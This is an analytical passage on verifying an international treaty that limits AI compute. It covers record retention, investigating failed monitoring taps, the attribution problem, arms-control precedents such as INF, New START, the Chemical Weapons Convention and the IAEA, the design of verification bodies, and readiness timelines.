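The treaty must also set how long the prover keeps its records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model. On their figures, storing it for a year would cost about 0.2% as much, so cost is unlikely to limit how long compact records are kept. Reliability is a bigger problem, because a prover fails any challenge for which it cannot produce the record. About 1% of hard disks typically fail each year, so a prover with a single copy would lose about 0.5% of a year's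 records by accident. An audit of 300 of those records would then have a 78% chance of finding at least one missing, even if the prover had done nothing wrong. A treaty could require two copies on separate disks and then treat a missing record as a violation. That would double the cost of disks but remove the easiest excuse for a missing record. The prover would also have to keep any records relevant to a dispute until the dispute ended.

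Stopping work costs far more than storage. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 accelerators earns about $100,000 a day, which works out to about $78 million a day for a site with 200,000. Scher and colleagues would fund their treaty organisation through contributions from the leading members, but that money is for running the organisation, and a company whose site had to shut down would want compensation. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model, because its council can consider making a state pay for an inspection it requested abusively. For AI, the verifier could pay for downtime when an investigation found nothing, and the prover could pay when it found a violation. They could split the cost of inconclusive investigations equally, which would give both sides a reason to keep them short.

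### Military data centres

A treaty that exempted military sites would leave an obvious place to cheat, but a state will not readily tell a rival where its military computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting small military data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware in a shared facility and seal the container. The owner could then move it anywhere. Its monitoring data would travel through the owner's network to hide the location. If the container lost contact for more than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

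They call the idea highly speculative and describe ways it could fail. A verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, see when each container's sensors registered it, and calculate where the containers were. Any repair would require another trip to the inspection facility. The idea also depends on an unguarded enclosure that can resist a state, and Cankaya doubts anyone can build one soon.

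A more limited agreement might be easier. Harack and colleagues describe one for states that worry mainly about the development of new models. The containers could then run finished models under light monitoring, while all training took place at large, known sites. A state that left the treaty would put its training sites at risk of attack but keep some of its military computing, which would reduce the temptation for either side to strike first.

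### Eighty-eight broken taps

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 taps, each of which runs for 100,000 hours on average before it fails. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of failures is

1,000 × 8,760 / 100,000 ≈ 88 a year

Innocent failures would occur roughly once every four days. Their yearly total would vary by chance, usually between about 70 and 106, so if the prover disabled five taps and disguised each as an ordinary breakdown, nobody could tell from the total.

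A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or audit software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these apart the attribution problem. The treaty deters nobody if the verifier excuses every anomaly, but it soon collapses if the verifier treats every anomaly as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

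The effect on deterrence is large, because deterrence depends on the chance of exposure multiplied by its cost. Suppose the monitors detect 95% of violations but investigators can attribute only one detection in five to the prover:

0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19

If monitoring detects 95% of violations but only a fifth of those detections can be attributed to the state responsible, the chance that the state faces consequences falls from 95% to 19%. The penalty needed to deter it rises from just over the value of the violation to more than five times that value. Raising detection to 99% would increase the chance of consequences only to about 20%, while attributing half of the detections would increase it to 47.5%. By this calculation, spending money on finding out why devices fail would deter violations more than spending it on detecting more anomalies.

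Investigators can make progress even with imperfect tests. Suppose tampering caused one of the year's tap failures, and a laboratory test flags 90% of tampered taps and 5% of untampered ones as suspicious.

| Suspicious results in a row | Innocent taps expected to produce them | Chance that such a tap was tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 88 | 1% |
| One | 4.4 | 17% |
| Two | 0.2 | 79% |
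| Three | 0.01 | 99% |

One suspicious result would be a poor basis for an accusation, but three would be a strong one if the tests were independent. If the same corrosion could produce all three results, the second and third would add little.

The tap's design can also rule out some excuses in advance. An honest prover that checks each hash on its way out would notice a wrong one almost immediately. The treaty could give it a short period, such as an hour, to object, after which the hash would bind it. The prover could not then wait until auditors challenged the record six months later to blame a faulty tap. Prompt objections would still need settling, because a prover might object falsely and the verifier cannot see the traffic to check. Harack and colleagues mention installing three independent systems on a link, one from each side and one from a third party. If two taps agreed and the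 third did not, investigators would know which to examine first.

### From a repeated check to a commission

Cankaya wants an agreed procedure that discloses more at each stage and always ends by attributing the problem to error or malice. No procedure can guarantee that, but one that starts with cheap steps would clear up many innocent faults before they became diplomatic incidents. It might look like this:

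| Step | What it can settle | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check on a different computer | Random errors and bugs in one machine | Gives a dishonest machine another chance to signal |
| Replace the device and lock the old one away under joint guard | Whether the fault lies in the device or in its power and cabling | A prover may have broken the device to get at its replacement |
| Examine the old device jointly | Wear, manufacturing defects and signs of tampering | May expose traffic left in memory, and may destroy evidence |
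| Inspect the site | Undeclared cables, hidden hardware and altered power supplies | Downtime and exposure of secrets |
| Refer the case to a commission | What the evidence means and what should follow | Delay and political bargaining |

Each step needs a deadline, or a guilty prover could stall for months on the first two. The old device must also stay under guard from the moment it fails, because a technician who throws it away removes the best evidence.

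Baker and colleagues propose a similar sequence for ambiguous findings of any kind. The verifier first asks for clarification. It can then concentrate on the suspicious site or group of staff, for example by checking a larger share of the records. The inconvenience gives an honest prover a reason to avoid careless mistakes. If doubts remain, the parties can allow tests that reveal more than a yes or a no, or let more people look at the prover's declarations and even let the verifier read the prover's code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that some or all of the prover's clusters shut down during the investigation.

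Harack and colleagues also propose a way for people to judge secret data without telling their government what they saw. Human assessors would work in a closed facility and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Their memories cannot be wiped like a computer's, so they might have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for several years. Under the strictest version, they would live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this is unworkable in most cases but possibly worth keeping for a dispute that would otherwise end the treaty.

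Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to stop a state from building a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. In the earlier example, 76% of violations are detected but never attributed. If the prover received a quarter of the full penalty for each of those, the expected penalty would double, from 19% to 38% of the full amount. But honest states would also be penalized, because their taps break too. The partial penalty would therefore have to be something an innocent state could tolerate, such as more frequent checks for the next six months rather than sanctions.

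### What happened when states accused each other

Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that found permanent commissions of experts useful for clearing up ambiguities, though the record of the main treaties is mixed.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, created a Special Verification Commission. In March 1990, Soviet officials moved missiles out of the Votkinsk factory before American inspectors could X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how the new monitoring scanner should work. The two sides then agreed on procedures, and the scanner went into use.

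A later dispute ended the treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had ended in 2001, so the commission had no new evidence from the ground. It met in 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in 2017, but did not settle the matter. The United States was reluctant to reveal intelligence, and Russia complained that it had seen no proof. The United States withdrew in 2019. This is an argument for making an AI treaty's inspection rights last as long as the limits they check.

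The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 on-site inspections under New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission handled many practical questions, but it could not resolve Russia's complaint that it was unable to confirm the conversion of some American bombers and submarine launch tubes. The inspections and commission worked for about nine years, then failed for reasons that had little to do with verification. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, postponed a meeting of the commission that November, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

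Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The executive council can block the request only with a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Even so, no member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. One common explanation is that an accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. An AI treaty could reduce that risk by giving each side a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year that it could use without making an accusation.

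From 2015, a joint body of the United Nations and the Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. After it blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in 2017. In 2018 the convention's members voted to let their organisation assign blame itself, which they could do because the decision needed only a majority vote.

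The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with technical anomalies most often. In 2003 its inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said they came from contaminated imported equipment. The agency obtained parts from Pakistan for comparison, and by 2005, about two years after the discovery, its results broadly supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Other questions about Iran's programme remained open. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, because plutonium samples did not match what the country had declared. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

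In some ambiguous cases, the IAEA recounts a facility's nuclear material, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and expensive. Auditors of an AI site cannot go back and count traffic that the taps missed. Two years would also be far too long if the suspected violation were a three-month training run.

### Rivals, agencies and third parties

The parties could verify each other directly, create an international agency, or invite a third country.

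| Arrangement | Who has to trust whom | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal verification | Each side trusts its own staff and devices | Quick to set up; uses national intelligence | No neutral judge when the two sides disagree |
| International agency | Both sides trust the agency to resist infiltration and pressure | More acceptable to provers; useful to smaller states | Slower to set up; lacks a major state's intelligence services |
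| Third-party presence | Both sides trust the third country not to help the other | Can break ties and witness examinations | Few countries are independent of both the United States and China |

Baker and colleagues expect a prover to trust a third party's good faith more readily than a rival's. They also mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Krawec, drawing on the IAEA's methods, rates hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because only a central body with real authority could require them.

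Scher and colleagues combine the first two options. A technical body would coordinate inspections, while the United States and China would each keep their own verification efforts and sit on an executive council with a veto over the body's decisions. This arrangement reflects the two countries' power, and both would probably insist on it. But the council would also approve challenge inspections, and because its proactive decisions would need consensus, either country could block an inspection of itself unless another clause made an exception. The history of the Syrian investigations suggests that this would matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, but that rule would not work with only two members, so a bilateral treaty would have to make the inspections automatic.

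Audits could also take place at a neutral site. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a third country that both sides would inspect and monitor, and where either might have the right to wipe the machines in an emergency. Auditors there could check a prover's records with both sides watching. Having several such sites would keep any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its site.

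Cankaya's design avoids this because confidential data never leaves the prover's site, even in encrypted form. The neutral data centre would also rely on security features in chips such as Nvidia's H100, which both sides would have to trust after inspection. Cankaya thinks rivals cannot establish that trust. His objection is strong for the most sensitive military records. For commercial models, a neutral site may be an acceptable compromise, since it would reduce the number of auditing environments to guard.

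### Intrusion, sovereignty and sabotage

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect some governments to see on-site inspections as intrusive and as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. They argue that how much inspection a state accepts will depend on how tense relations are and how seriously it takes the risks of AI. Taps that send out only hashes address part of the objection, but inspectors are still needed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections, but only four included monitoring devices outside the chip. The comparison did not assess legal or sovereignty problems.

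Domestic law is probably the easier part of the sovereignty question. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They suggest that the government could compel owners to move their chips if it paid compensation. Taiwan is harder, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, which could serve as a model. Harack and colleagues describe indirect verification, in which a national regulator checks the country's companies and outsiders check the regulator. Parties being verified would prefer this, but it gives little assurance when the government itself may be cheating.

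States have two reasons to fear sabotage. First, a verifier's device could break the prover's network. Spare hardware and passive taps reduce that risk, and the prover can inspect how devices are connected. Second, the treaty's register of every large cluster would be useful to a military planner, and gathering chips in fewer places would make them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage, because the threat of losing the chips would discourage a state from breaking out of the treaty. A state that expected to comply might still see the register as a list of targets. The largest data centres are hard to hide, so the register would reveal most about the small and military ones. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any monitoring tool that can also enforce rules, and would require several parties to approve its use.

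### Months for inspectors, years for chips

Published estimates of readiness range from immediately to five years or more, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What could be ready | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Physical inspections to locate and count chips | At once |
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Most of the technical methods they review | After years of research |
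| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Taps, sensors and chip features that a state could not get around | After substantial research progress; no date |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Rules on computations in data centres | Not yet; within about five years of serious effort |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Moving large clusters into declared sites | 120 days |
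| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Security features for monitoring chips remotely | Two to five years to develop; one to two years to retrofit if chips are already tracked |
| Cankaya (2026) | Monitoring equipment added to existing sites | Weeks or months to deploy |

Cankaya's figure looks like the outlier because it is a requirement he sets for the design and covers only deployment. The red-team tests and false-alarm study he also calls for would have to come before deployment. Harack and colleagues include that kind of preparation in their estimate, so it is the better guide to when a government could rely on the results. None of these reports says that states can rely on technical monitoring alone today.

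Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology, so a treaty could start with inspectors, cameras and chip counts, and add taps as the devices passed their tests. Scher and colleagues also propose a staged approach, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Early stages would also produce the data needed to solve the attribution problem. A year of running taps at a few volunteer sites, where nobody had a reason to cheat, would show how often the devices fail and what an innocent failure looks like.

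Waiting makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a violation that once took 8,100 accelerators would take 100 after four years, and the same inspectors would have to cover many more sites.
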